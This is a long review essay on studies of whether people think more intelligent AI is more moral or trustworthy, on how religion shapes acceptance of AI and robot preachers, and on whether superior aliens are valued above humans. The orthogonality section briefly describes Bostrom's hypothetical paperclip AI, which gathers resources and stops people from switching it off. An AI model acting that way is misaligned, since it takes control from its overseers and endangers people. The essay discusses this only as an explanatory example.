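If people think that intelligence makes a machine care more about them, they should also feel safer with it. In most of the studies, they trusted the more intelligent machine more, but they did not reliably see it as less dangerous. The table gives average ratings for the less intelligent AI and then the more intelligent one in the eight studies that used seven-point scales. In the last two rows, the morality column shows moral motivation.

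| Less intelligent AI | More intelligent AI | Morality | Trustworthiness | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI that cannot match humans | Future AI that surpasses humans | 2.57 → 3.20 | 3.26 → 3.80 | 4.05 → 5.08 |
| Fails at vaccine research | Finds a promising vaccine | 2.72 → 3.65 | 3.10 → 4.63 | 4.39 → 4.07 |
| Comparable to existing chatbots | Superintelligent | 3.22 → 3.46 | 3.82 → 3.64 | 4.06 → 4.89 |
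| Basic autonomous AI | Superintelligent autonomous AI | 2.68 → 3.12 | 2.96 → 3.37 | 3.92 → 4.81 |
| Very low intelligence | Extremely high intelligence | 2.55 → 3.49 | 2.70 → 4.29 | 4.38 → 4.39 |
| Very low intelligence | Much higher after a breakthrough | 2.43 → 3.54 | 2.49 → 4.29 | 4.49 → 4.51 |
| Poor at achieving goals | Very good at achieving goals | 2.77 → 4.03 | 2.51 → 4.48 | 4.60 → 4.49 |
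| Poor at achieving goals | Much better after a breakthrough | 2.76 → 4.51 | 2.48 → 4.52 | 4.68 → 4.31 |

Perceived morality rose in all eight studies and trust in seven. Perceived danger rose clearly in three studies, barely changed in three, and fell in the vaccine study and the last study, though the evidence for both declines was weak. In the slider study, people expected the same breakthrough to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy (by 18 points) and more dangerous (by 13).

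Myers and Everett suggest that intelligence both raises and lowers people's fear of a machine. A more intelligent machine is more capable of causing harm, but people also assume it is less inclined to. Which effect is stronger could differ from study to study.

How dangerous people thought the less intelligent AI was may also matter. In the three studies where danger clearly rose, they rated it only moderately dangerous, at around 4. In the others they rated it at about 4.4 or higher, perhaps because an incompetent machine is also a hazard, like a self-driving car that can't recognize pedestrians. Making such a machine highly intelligent could remove one danger while adding another. But the slider study doesn't fit this explanation, because OmegaAI started with very low intelligence and people still expected it to become more dangerous.

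The main result also seems to depend on how capable the AI was to begin with. When OmegaAI began as roughly the equal of existing chatbots, superintelligence raised its morality rating by only 0.24 points (*d* = 0.22), and people trusted it slightly less. Of the eight comparisons, this one is most like a company releasing a better version of a chatbot people already use. The much larger effects in other studies may come partly from people's low opinion of a machine that can hardly do anything.

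Intelligence didn't make Tom seem safer either. Myers and Everett write in their discussion that higher intelligence reduced fear of humans, but their supplement shows that average fear of Tom rose with his intelligence in all five studies that included him. In one of those studies, the rise was too small to be statistically significant.

These results are a problem for questionnaires that treat danger as the opposite of trust. One widely used scale for trust in automation gives people a lower trust score if they believe a system will have harmful effects. Someone who thought a superintelligent machine was both well-meaning and dangerous could get a middling score, as if she had no strong feelings about it.

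What people mean by trust also depends on the machine. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes performance trust, which concerns whether a system works, from moral trust, which concerns whether it is ethical and sincere. It describes a study of trust in 20 AI systems, *Trust in artificial intelligence is agent-specific and multidimensional* (Claessens and Everett, 2026). Ratings of performance and morality both predicted overall trust, but performance was the stronger predictor for some systems, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones. A driver who wants the fastest route has little reason to consider the map's morality, but better performance in a weapon is reassuring only to someone who already trusts its choice of targets.

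In Myers and Everett's slider study, expected changes in moral motivation also predicted trust better than expected changes in moral competence. Among participants who expected the same change in motivation, those who expected a bigger gain in competence trusted the agent slightly less. Like the con artist, an agent can understand right and wrong without caring about them.

### Why people might make the inference

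A halo effect could explain part of the pattern. Myers and Everett argue that it can't explain all of it, because the effects differed between Tom and OmegaAI, and because intelligence raised perceived moral competence more than perceived moral motivation. That rules out a halo that improves every judgment equally, but a halo could be stronger for some traits than others. The danger ratings support their argument better, because people who thought better of an intelligent machine in every respect would not have rated it as more dangerous in three of the studies.

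People may instead be applying what they believe about humans, whose mental sharpness does have some connection to good behaviour. *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* cites experiments in which sleep-deprived participants were more likely than rested ones to cheat in a trivia test and to behave badly at work. The experiments suggest that moral behaviour depends partly on ordinary mental functions, though being awake isn't the same as being intelligent. Humans also rely on cooperation, so ignoring other people's interests is often unwise. A machine need not depend on anyone's goodwill, but greater intelligence raised OmegaAI's morality rating more than Tom's in one of the before-and-after studies, and its moral motivation more than his in the other. In the slider study, people expected similar changes in OmegaAI and Tom.

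Participants might also have assumed that the developers would make a powerful machine behave well. Myers and Everett think this is less likely, because the breakthrough in their stories was only in intelligence and because people made the same inference about Tom. But a reader could still assume that the company had worked on safety too, even if the story didn't mention it.

The study materials may also have encouraged people to infer goodness from intelligence. In one study, Myers and Everett asked participants what they expected OmegaAI to be like "given" its high intelligence, which may have prompted them to treat intelligence as relevant to every question. Myers and Everett also acknowledge that the intelligent AI in the vaccine pilot had found a way to save lives, so people may have been responding to the good it had done rather than to its intelligence.

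The participants were all from the United Kingdom and took part online, most ratings relied on a single question, and OmegaAI is imaginary. People who knew more about AI gave much the same answers as those who knew less. Myers and Everett propose repeating the work in other cultures and with animals or hypothetical aliens, so for now we can only guess whether the townspeople would expect the same goodness from their visitor.

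### Superhuman people

Experiments on brain implants seem to suggest the opposite. Koverola, Kunnari and colleagues (2022), in *Treatments approved, boosts eschewed*, asked people about implants that improved memory, general intelligence or emotional stability. Participants generally approved of treating an ailment, and even of raising someone to the best level a human can reach, but were more opposed to superhuman levels. Myers and Everett describe the results as linking superhuman cognitive ability to being seen as immoral and less human.

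One possible explanation is that enhancing a human brain strikes some people as unnatural or impure, an objection that makes little sense for a machine, which is already artificial. Koverola and colleagues found that people who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters, and those with more conservative moral views, opposed enhancement more strongly. People who knew more science fiction were more approving.

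The two sets of results may not conflict, however. Koverola and colleagues mainly measured whether people approved of the implants and thought them fair, not how they expected someone with an implant to behave. A person could object to athletes taking drugs without expecting those athletes to be cruel. Participants in Myers and Everett's studies did predict character, and they thought Tom slightly more moral after his pill made him superhumanly intelligent. But he had started with very low intelligence, so they might have seen the pill partly as a treatment.

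### The orthogonality thesis

Many AI safety researchers think we can infer little about an agent's goals from its intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this view as the orthogonality thesis in 2012, and Stuart Armstrong defended it in 2013. The thesis is that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goals, meaning the things it pursues for their own sake. This is a claim about what is possible, so intelligence and good behaviour could still usually go together.

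Bostrom's best-known example is an AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips. If it became more intelligent, it would find better ways to get metal and build factories, and might eventually see human bodies as raw material. It would not need to hate anyone to do this. It would also have reasons to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off, because both would help it make more paperclips. These intermediate aims would help with nearly any other final goal too, which AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence.

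The argument for the thesis draws on Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought". Intelligence, in the sense relevant here, helps an agent predict what will happen and choose means to its ends. But facts about the world don't imply that anything ought to happen unless the agent already values something. Armstrong asks how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry, when more skill would only help it win more games.

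Several philosophical traditions reject this separation. Socrates argued that virtue is a kind of knowledge and that nobody does wrong knowingly. On that view, an agent that fully understood what was good would pursue it. Kant based moral agency on rationality. The twentieth-century philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that an agent contradicts itself if it doesn't respect the basic rights of other agents. One AI researcher has suggested that, with only mild constraints, AI systems would converge on a shared morality for this reason.

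Moral realists believe there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. A more intelligent agent might be better at discovering them, as it would be at discovering facts of physics. This suggests only that the agent would probably have more moral competence. To conclude that it would behave well, a realist must also assume that recognizing a moral reason motivates any rational agent to act on it. Some philosophers, including Thomas Nagel, have defended that claim. Highly intelligent psychopaths seem to be counterexamples, since they can know what others consider wrong without feeling motivated to avoid it. Socrates might reply that they don't truly understand why it is wrong.

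Other critics appeal to evidence about AI. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to study robot ethics, interprets its results as a challenge to the thesis. It argues that AI naturally gains common sense as it approaches general intelligence, making the paperclip scenario unlikely. But a machine with common sense could understand that its makers never wanted the planet turned into paperclips and still not care what they wanted.

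### Whether the inference is a mistake

Participants could defend their expectation that intelligent agents will be good by pointing to real AI systems. Myers and Everett cite research in which more capable language models matched human moral judgments more closely, which they attribute largely to deliberate training. Developers have people rate a model's answers and train it to give answers that people prefer. They also train models on written principles and test them by trying to provoke bad behaviour. According to Myers and Everett, a highly capable model does not show the same alignment if it has not had such training or if someone has modified it to remove the training's effects.

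Greater intelligence may be a fair sign of better behaviour among models from companies that invest in safety. It is a poor sign when a developer cuts safety work to keep up with competitors, or releases a model that has never had safety training. Similarly, fast cars often have better brakes than slow ones because manufacturers fit them. A buyer who assumes that a fast car will stop well may usually be right, but she would be wrong about one whose owner had tuned the engine and kept the old brakes.

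The vignettes resemble the tuned car example, since the breakthrough improved only OmegaAI's intelligence. Unless participants assumed some safety work that the story didn't mention, they had reason to expect more moral competence but little reason to expect more moral motivation. Someone who accepts the Socratic or Kantian view would disagree, although nothing in the studies suggests that participants relied on either view.

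Myers and Everett go further and argue that people may be wrong about a model's motivation even when it has been carefully trained. In their view, such training makes a model comply with human preferences without making it care about human welfare. This claim is harder to establish, because compliance and concern could produce the same behaviour in ordinary use, and philosophers disagree about what it would take for a machine to care about anything. The difference would matter most in situations unlike those the developers trained for, where a model that had only learned to win approval might stop behaving well.

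Voters and politicians who think that smarter machines are automatically safer may also see less need for the work that has made today's models behave well, which would make their belief less accurate.

The townspeople have even less evidence to rely on, because nobody has trained the alien to treat humans well. They might reason that its species must be able to live and work together, since building a starship takes a great deal of cooperation, but people who cooperate closely with one another have often treated outsiders terribly.

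## How ideas about gods shape the acceptance of machines

Some of the townspeople already take direction from a god they believe to be far more powerful than the alien. People have obeyed gods for longer than any other powerful non-human agent, and religious people are used to trusting an intelligence they can't see. If that habit carries over, believers should be more willing than their neighbours to follow an alien or a piece of software. But they could also be less willing, because they think they already have a god to follow.

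### God, government and the need for control

Most people dislike the thought that events are random. According to compensatory control theory, they would rather be in control themselves, but when they can't be, it helps to believe that something else is. The theory predicts that people who feel less control over their own lives will believe more firmly in a God who directs events, or give more support to a government that does. Aaron Kay and colleagues tested this prediction in *God and the Government* (2008).

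In one experiment, half the participants described a recent good event they had controlled completely, and the other half described one they had not controlled at all. The second group expressed more belief in a God who controls the universe. When the questions presented God as a creator instead of a controller, the recall task made no difference, so participants did not seem to be looking for religious comfort in general. In another experiment, a reduced sense of control led people to defend their social and political system. In *God or country* (2010), Kay and other colleagues argued that God and government can substitute for each other, so belief in one should rise when the other looks unstable.

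A capable machine might then be a third substitute. But the finding about God came from groups of only nine people, and a much larger experiment did not replicate it. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, including Kay, repeated the experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States (*Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, 2019). On a seven-point scale of belief in a controlling God, Dutch participants who recalled an uncontrolled event averaged 2.55, and the others averaged 2.76. The American averages were 3.37 and 3.20, respectively. The Dutch results were about five times as likely if the task had no effect as if it had the predicted effect, and the American results were about eleven times as likely.

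This result is better evidence against the recall task than against the theory, because the task didn't make participants feel less in control of their lives, although they agreed that they had little control over the event they described. One American wrote about a neighbour who had quietly paid for dinner, which would give someone little reason to look for divine order. Americans who generally felt less in control believed somewhat more in a controlling God, but this correlation was absent among Dutch participants. The belief could also be the cause of the American correlation, since someone who thinks God plans everything has a reason to feel less in control.

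The wider theory has more support. *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world* combined 55 studies and found that reducing people's sense of control moderately increased their tendency to see patterns and other structure in the world (a correlation of 0.25). Hoogeveen and colleagues cite a reanalysis that put the figure nearer 0.19 after adjusting for unpublished results. But seeing patterns is very different from obeying an authority, so the theory gives only weak grounds for predicting that people who feel powerless will welcome a machine in charge.

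### Thinking about God before taking advice

Religion could also affect people's view of machines by lowering their opinion of humans. Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, reported eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 participants. They prompted some participants to think about God and then measured how willing people were to consider recommendations from humans and from AI on choices including entertainment, food, mutual funds and dental procedures. Participants who had thought about God relied less on human recommenders and were more open to the AI.

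Karataş and Cutright argue that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes. On this account, people's usual preference for human advisers over AI weakens, even if nobody thinks AI resembles God. One experiment tested the alternative that people link God and AI because both are mysterious, and did not support it. Karataş and Cutright also found a matching pattern in survey data from 53,563 people in 21 countries on the use of robo-advisers, programs that manage investments. These data can't show that thinking about God caused the pattern.

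The experiments have not replicated well either. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the five online experiments, following the original procedures closely. FORRT's replication database lists the outcome as a failure. In four of the five, the correlation between thinking about God and relying on AI was between 0.00 and 0.03. Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments and could not say why their results differed from the original ones.

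*Reply to Moore et al* (Karataş and Cutright, 2024) pointed to two possible reasons: how well participants followed the instructions and what they already thought of AI. Both are worth checking, but if the effect appears only in attentive people with certain prior attitudes, it is much narrower than the original paper suggested.

The first step in the explanation may still be right. *How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences* reports two studies in Japan, with 168 and 120 participants, in which people who wrote about God felt smaller than people who wrote about their daily activities. But a person can feel small without changing their mind about who is in charge of the world. In one of the experiments in *A series of replication attempts of experimental awe-induction effects*, 300 people watched an awe-inspiring, amusing or neutral video. The first video inspired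 awe but didn't increase belief in God, and it increased belief in supernatural control only compared with the neutral video. Similarly, the alien's landing might awe the townspeople without making them more inclined to see a higher power at work.

### Whether people think of AI as godlike

Karataş and Cutright's account doesn't require people to see any likeness between God and AI, but some evidence suggests that they do. In the first study in Nicolas Spatola and Karolina Urbanska's *God-like robots* (2020), participants rated their positive and negative attitudes to various beings, and the researchers grouped the beings that received similar ratings. AI and robots were grouped with divine beings, while humans were grouped with other animals.

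The second study tested associations that participants might not report. A word for a divine, artificial or natural being flashed too briefly for participants to notice it. They then saw a string of letters and had to decide as fast as they could whether it was a real word. After words for either gods or machines, participants recognized religious words faster than neutral ones. Spatola and Urbanska concluded that people make sense of unfamiliar machines partly by using their existing ideas about gods.

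Such an association is much weaker than a belief. Reading "doctor" helps people recognize "nurse" without making them think that doctors are nurses. The link might come from fiction, since AI often has a godlike role in films such as *The Matrix*, as Groza, Moldovan and colleagues (2026) point out. Similar attitude ratings are also ambiguous, because people could find both gods and robots impressive and frightening for unrelated reasons.

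If people see AI as godlike, it could become a rival to God. The psychologist Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues investigated this in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023). In one experiment, 1,400 people read about three advances either in AI or in other sciences, in matching fields such as medicine and agriculture. Those who read about AI then reported less religious conviction than those who read about other sciences. The researchers suspected that people see AI, like God, as working outside the laws of nature. To avoid suggesting this to participants, the researchers asked only how closely people associated each field with discovering and applying those laws, which they acknowledged is not the same as asking whether a technology is bound by them.

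### Robots in the pulpit

In the same year, Jackson and another group of colleagues studied robot preachers in places of worship. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023) begins with a study at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar has preached since 2019. Mindar has a humanlike face and a bare metal body, and it represents Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion. The researchers surveyed 398 visitors who had just heard a sermon from either Mindar or a human priest. On a five-point scale, visitors rated Mindar's credibility at 3.12 on average and the priest's at 3.51. Those who had heard Mindar also gave less money to the temple.

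The visitors had not been randomly assigned to a preacher, so the two audiences may have differed from the start. People who came to see a famous robot might have been tourists with little interest in supporting the temple. In the second experiment, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, the researchers avoided this problem by randomly assigning 239 people to hear the same sermon from a human priest or from Pepper, a small humanoid robot. Again the robot seemed less credible and brought in smaller donations. Its listeners were also less willing to pass on the message or hand out flyers for the temple.

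In a third study, 274 American Christians read a sermon online. Some were told that a preacher had written it, and others that an advanced AI had. Readers found the same text less credible when they thought it came from the AI, partly because they thought the AI was less able to think and feel.

These results suggest that people do not simply transfer their reverence for gods to machines. Mindar had a sacred setting, a sacred text and the form of a sacred being, but it persuaded people less than an ordinary priest did. However, the gap in Kyoto was only 0.39 points, and many visitors found the robot reasonably credible. Mindar and Pepper also delivered fixed sermons, whereas a chatbot can answer a worshipper's questions, and people may judge chatbots by different standards.

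### Oracles and chatbots

In *Animals, Robots, Gods*, the anthropologist Webb Keane argues that people meeting a new kind of almost-human thing draw on practices they already have for dealing with beings at the edge of the human, such as spirits, prey animals and the dead. His account fits the Buddhist funerals that some Japanese owners have held for their robot dogs. The ritual already existed, so the owners could use it without first needing a theory of machine consciousness.

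Consulting an oracle is the practice closest to using a chatbot. The client can't inspect the source of the oracle's answer, and the answer is often so vague that the client has to work out how it applies. Keane sees something similar in conversations with AI, where users supply much of the meaning. A client can take an oracle seriously without worshipping it, and can consult another if the answer is unhelpful.

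Keane draws on cases from many societies, so his evidence shows the range of what people do but not how common any of it is. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) write in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* that his book emphasizes cultural practices, while two other recent books on animals and AI emphasize science and philosophy. They think the arguments in all three books, taken at face value, point to more radical changes in how humans treat non-humans than their authors recommend.

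Recent surveys of Americans fit the comparison with oracles fairly well. In two preregistered studies, Zheng, Law and colleagues (*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, 2026) asked 695 people how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot. People who prayed and attended services more often sought such advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. The relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics.

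Zheng and colleagues then tested possible explanations for this link. Participants who were more religious also sought moral advice more often from 13 other sources that had nothing to do with religion or AI. In the statistical models, this general habit accounted for just over three-quarters of the explained part of the link in the first study and just under two-thirds in the second. The belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral questions accounted for most of the rest. Religious participants were also more deferential to authority in general, but neither this nor a tendency to see chatbots as humanlike helped explain their use of chatbots once the other factors were in the model.

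So these believers seem to treat a chatbot as one more adviser. The statistical models can't establish causes, though, because the researchers measured everything at one point in time. Some people also tend to choose high numbers on any scale, so if they say they often consult everyone else, they will say they often consult chatbots too. The belief in chatbots' moral authority is a less certain part of the explanation, because its link with religious behaviour in the second study was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for demographics.

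Other research links higher religiosity to more negative attitudes toward AI. *God or the Machine* (2026) reports this pattern in two studies, one of 1,021 people in Chile and one of 411 religious Americans. The second study examined whether a belief that God made humans in his own image, or an aversion to "playing God", might help explain the link. Religious institutions have also been wary of AI. Zheng and colleagues mention that the Vatican has warned against putting an artefact in God's place, and that an AI "priest" on the website Catholic.com lost its clerical title within two days of launch after a public backlash.

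These findings may be compatible, because *God or the Machine* measured general attitudes and perceived threat, whereas Zheng and colleagues asked about behaviour. A churchgoer could fear what AI will do to society and still ask a chatbot whether she should lend her brother money. Neither study measured whether people would feel obliged to do what the machine said.

### Commitment and concern

Jackson and colleagues explain the robots' poor showing with a theory about how people decide whom to believe. People can easily say things they don't believe, so a learner who trusted every confident speaker would often be misled. Joseph Henrich, who helped develop the theory of prestige, argued that people therefore look for sacrifices that a speaker wouldn't make unless he believed what he was saying. A priest who fasts, gives up marriage or risks prison for his faith shows that he means it. A robot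 can recite the priest's sermon perfectly, but it can't show belief through sacrifice because it has no appetite to deny and no other life to give up.

Believers don't ask a god for the same proof, but many think it has the qualities the robot seems to lack. God's high Agency rating in the mind-perception survey suggests that they think he is moral, and they also think he wants things to go well for them. Many think he has a right to command them, perhaps because he made them. The cartoon characters that infants expected to win a contest had unusual powers but none of these qualities.

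People are less sure that machines care about anyone than that God does, even when a machine is as intelligent as Myers and Everett's OmegaAI became. A user who doubts that a chatbot cares about her has little reason to follow advice she can't check, and believers often can't check God's instructions.

The contrast doesn't hold for every god, because some gods aren't thought to care about morality. The ancient poets Hobbes discusses described gods who stole, and people in many societies make offerings to spirits they fear and don't trust. Someone who thinks of gods this way might find a powerful, indifferent machine familiar, and try to appease it without admiring it.

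An alien could be more persuasive than either robot preacher because it might have something to lose. If it stayed to repair the failing dam and got hurt, the townspeople would have some evidence that it meant what it said about the flood.

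## Whether superior aliens are thought to matter more than humans

Suppose the dam bursts after all, and a rescuer has room in her boat for one more passenger. Her neighbour clings to one roof, and the alien lies injured and helpless on another. If a more advanced mind makes a life more valuable, she should take the alien. She would probably take the neighbour, but it isn't obvious why. She might think she owes more to her own kind, or that humans matter more than anything else.

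### Humans and cleverer chimpanzees

Caviola and colleagues put choices like hers to Americans in six studies. They recruited 2,217 people and analysed the answers of the 1,919 who passed checks of attention and understanding. They began with the idea that people value humans more than animals because humans have more advanced minds. If that were the only reason, people would value an animal with an equally advanced mind as much as a human.

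The first study described scientists observing how chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans solve puzzles. Participants read that a chimpanzee and a human at the same level had the same mental capacities, and that all of them could suffer equally. Two individuals then caught a lethal disease, and there was medicine for only one. When the chimpanzee was the more capable of the two, 66.0% of the 250 participants would still save the human and 13.6% would save the chimpanzee. The rest thought both choices equally right.

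In the second study, 253 people considered humans and chimpanzees whose minds ranged from animal level to above human level. When the chimpanzee was more capable than the human, 53.3% favoured the human, 28.9% favoured the chimpanzee and 17.8% favoured neither. Almost twice as many people favoured the human as the chimpanzee, but 53.3% is too close to half to show that most people would favour the human in such cases. The figures also combine three dilemmas, in one of which the chimpanzee was only as clever as an ordinary human and the human had an animal-level mind, so the result is only partly about superior beings.

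Mental capacity did affect participants' choices. The share favouring the human rose to 70.0% when the two were equally capable and 85.0% when the human was more capable. But participants applied this standard unevenly, choosing the more capable of two chimpanzees (61.7%) more often than the more capable of two humans (51.4%). This unevenness could itself be a form of speciesism.

### Aliens from clever and dull species

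Some philosophers say that severely impaired humans have full moral standing because they belong to a species whose typical members have advanced minds. On this view, a brilliant chimpanzee matters less because most chimpanzees are not brilliant. Caviola and colleagues invented an alien species, the Atlans, to test whether ordinary people reason this way.

The 559 participants were split into three groups. One group read that typical Atlans had complex language, culture and politics, as humans do. Another read that typical Atlans had much more basic minds, and the third read about monkeys. Each species also had a few exceptional members, so an Atlan with a basic mind was impaired in the first group's description but typical in the second's. Participants chose whom to help in four dilemmas that set a human against a non-human.

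The typical intelligence of the species did not significantly affect whom participants favoured. When Atlans were typically advanced, 55.1% of participants favoured the humans, 8.6% favoured the Atlans and 36.4% would flip a coin. When Atlans were typically basic, the figures were 60.2%, 7.7% and 32.0%. Participants were much less willing to treat monkeys as equals, and 85.3% favoured the humans over the monkeys.

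An individual Atlan's own mind mattered more. When an advanced Atlan from the clever species competed with a human who had a basic mind, the average answer was almost exactly at the scale's point for flipping a coin. So on average, people treated an intelligent alien as mattering about as much as a severely impaired human, but not more. However, even the advanced Atlans were about as clever as ordinary humans, so this study can't show how people would treat a much cleverer alien.

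### Loyalty to one's species

Someone who puts humans first could hold one of two views. According to species-relativism, members of every species should favour their own, so a human should save a human and an Atlan should save an Atlan. Caviola and colleagues compare this view to that of an American who says "America first" and accepts that a French person may put France first. According to species-absolutism, humans matter more no matter who is choosing, so even an Atlan should save the human.

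Under both views, a human rescuer should do the same thing, so the researchers varied the rescuer's species. In one study, 394 people read about an accident that trapped humans and chimpanzees of similar ability. Only one individual, either a human or a chimpanzee, could bring them food. When participants had to choose which group should be fed, 79% said a human rescuer should feed the humans, and 60% said a chimpanzee rescuer should feed the chimpanzees. Most participants therefore accepted some loyalty to one's own species from the chimpanzee, but less than from the human.

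In the next study, 214 people judged whom a rescuer should save in choices between humans, Atlans and a second alien species, the Bredlans. All three had equally advanced minds. Participants could say that the rescuer should save one or the other, or flip a coin.

| Rescuer | Choice | Save the first | Flip a coin | Save the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human or Atlan | 55.8% | 43.2% | 1.0% |
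| Atlan | Human or Atlan | 13.6% | 46.3% | 40.1% |
| Human | Human or Bredlan | 48.1% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
| Atlan | Human or Bredlan | 18.2% | 71.8% | 10.0% |
| Human | Atlan or Bredlan | 2.9% | 95.2% | 1.9% |
| Atlan | Atlan or Bredlan | 45.5% | 48.2% | 6.3% |

Many participants were species-relativists. Few thought a human should prefer an Atlan to a Bredlan, but nearly half thought an Atlan should. There was less support for species-absolutism. The clearest test of it is an Atlan choosing between a human and a Bredlan, because neither is its own kind. Most people wanted a coin flip, while 18.2% chose the human and 10.0% the Bredlan. More people wanted a human to save the human in the first pair (55.8%) than wanted an Atlan to save the Atlan (40.1%). The researchers had expected religious people to be more absolutist, since several religions give humans a special place in creation, but found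 no link.

In every row of the table, at least 43% of people chose to flip a coin, thinking that species shouldn't decide who lives. They may have felt freer to say so because no one has faced a real choice between saving a relative and saving an Atlan.

The last study asked 249 people about harm as well as help. This time the typical Atlan had a basic mind, like a monkey's. More participants would help a human if it meant neglecting a monkey (81.8%) than if it meant neglecting an Atlan (63.3%). Fewer would actively harm the other being to help a human, but more would harm a monkey (57%) than an Atlan (35.1%). Participants rated the two species about equally intelligent and equally similar to humans, but thought the monkey was much more of an animal. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may have a specific bias against animals that only partly extends to aliens. They treat this as tentative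 because people may simply find it harder to imagine a clever monkey than a clever alien.

### A monkey cleverer than any person

Earlier research found that most children aged five to nine would save ten dogs over one human, while most adults would save one human over even a hundred dogs. *Becoming Speciesist* reports two experiments that tested whether children differ from adults because they care less about species or because they care less about intelligence.

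The participants were 152 children aged 6 to 10 and 155 adults, from the United States and Spain. They heard about a magical snowfall that had made some people and monkeys very clever and others less so. Two boats were sinking, and participants could save the passenger in one. The researchers scored saving the person as −1, saving the monkey as 1 and being unable to decide as 0.

When the person and the monkey were equally clever, adults strongly favoured the person, with average scores of −0.62 in the United States and −0.60 in Spain. The children's averages were only −0.14 and −0.18. Another question compared a very clever person with a monkey cleverer than any human. Adults favoured the person only slightly (−0.20 and −0.09), and children favoured the monkey (0.41 and 0.45).

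This experiment came closest to testing the choice between the neighbour and the alien, and it supports "humans first" less than the Atlan studies do. The monkey's superior mind removed most of the adults' preference for the person, though they did not clearly prefer the monkey. They may not have thought its life was worth more for its own sake. They might have expected a uniquely clever monkey to be useful, perhaps by inventing medicines, or might have wanted to save something so rare. The American children's answers are consistent with this doubt, because on average they did not prefer a clever person to a less clever one.

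### Which signs of a mind count

Intelligence is only one reason to care about an alien. Jared Piazza and Steve Loughnan tested its effect in 2016 with an invented alien species called trablans. People who learned that an animal or alien was more intelligent were more likely to object to eating it, according to *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments* (Mazor, Risoli and colleagues, 2026). Piazza and Loughnan found an exception for pigs, which many people are used to eating. Pigs' intelligence did little to change participants' moral concern for them.

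Mazor and colleagues asked which signs of consciousness affect people's choices. In three experiments with 652 participants, they described pairs of alien species on a distant planet. In the second and third experiments, the two species in each pair differed in only one way. In the scenario, a fire trapped a group of each species, and participants could save only one.

One group always consisted of ten aliens with the trait in question. For each new participant, the other group grew by one alien if the previous participant had saved the ten, and shrank by one otherwise. Over a chain of about a hundred people, its size tended to settle where participants were about equally likely to choose either group.

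In the second experiment, participants valued ten aliens that could distinguish very similar shades of red as much as about 16 that could not. They valued ten that could learn to connect a light with a treat arriving a second later as much as about 15 that could not. The figure was only about 12.6 for recognizing oneself in a mirror, although participants took this ability as the strongest sign of consciousness. It was about 12.2 for having DNA made of the same components as human DNA, and having two limbs instead of five made almost no difference.

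Both species in one pair sometimes stole food, but only one tried to hide when caught, a sign of self-awareness. Participants thought the hiders were more conscious but did not value their lives more (9.7). Hiding might have made the aliens seem sly, and people tend to grant less moral standing to creatures that seem harmful.

These results conflict with the Kantian idea that a being's worth comes from its self-awareness. But participants may have cared less about eyesight than the numbers suggest, because they couldn't flip a coin and knew of only one difference between the groups besides their size. Humans also have all the traits tested, so the experiments don't show whether people would give extra concern to an alien with far richer senses than ours.

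Participants who saved aliens with human-like DNA also rated them as more conscious, while those who saved the other group saw no difference. People might care about human biology because they take it as a sign of consciousness, but the participants might equally have chosen first and then justified their choice. A further experiment found no evidence that beliefs about consciousness explained the preference.

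Research on how people expect to react to alien contact adds little about moral standing. In *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?* (2018), Jung Yul Kwon and colleagues asked about 500 people to write about an imagined announcement that scientists had found alien microbes. The responses contained much more positive language than negative, and people expected to react more positively than humanity as a whole would. Because the aliens were microbes, the study didn't test whether people would put a superior alien's life ahead of a human's.

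### Which side to take

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to one's own species in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He agreed with critics of speciesism that humans have no special importance to the universe, but he thought people who put humans first need only claim that humans matter more to them. When people hear that there are human beings in a burning building, they send help without first asking about the victims' mental capacities. Williams thought racism worked differently, because racists who had to justify themselves seldom treated race as a sufficient reason and instead made false claims about people's intelligence or character.

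Williams tested his view by imagining aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to species or culture causes instability, so they propose to painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate, and others would resist in the name of humanity. Williams thought the resisters would appeal to a loyalty that people already have. People seldom need to state it, because no other species on Earth can express a loyalty of its own in return.

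Williams then made the case harder by supposing that the aliens, who know human history well, might conclude that humans can't be reformed and that their part of the universe won't improve until they are gone. Someone who had renounced all partiality towards humans might be reluctant to agree, but couldn't be sure the reluctance was more than prejudice. Williams thought the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

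Peter Singer, who popularized the word "speciesism", replied that people have heard this question before, in wars and political witch-hunts. He said it divides everyone into "us" and "them" and distracts them from asking what is right. This is a good reason not to let the question end the argument, but it doesn't remove Williams's hard case. A strict utilitarian might have to side with the aliens if they were correct about all the facts, but could still doubt that they ever would be, since killing billions of people who want to live would do enormous harm.

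Julian Savulescu also rejected Williams's position, in an essay subtitled "What Do We Owe the Gods?" He considered people who might enhance themselves so much that they no longer belonged to the human species. He thought that what others owed them would depend on traits such as their capacity to reason, rather than their species.

The experiments give both sides some support. Participants who wanted the Atlan to save another Atlan were applying something like Williams's principle impartially. About as many wanted a coin flip, which is closer to Singer and Savulescu's position. The 13.6% who thought an Atlan should save a human over its own kind can't appeal to Williams, because he denied that humans have absolute importance.

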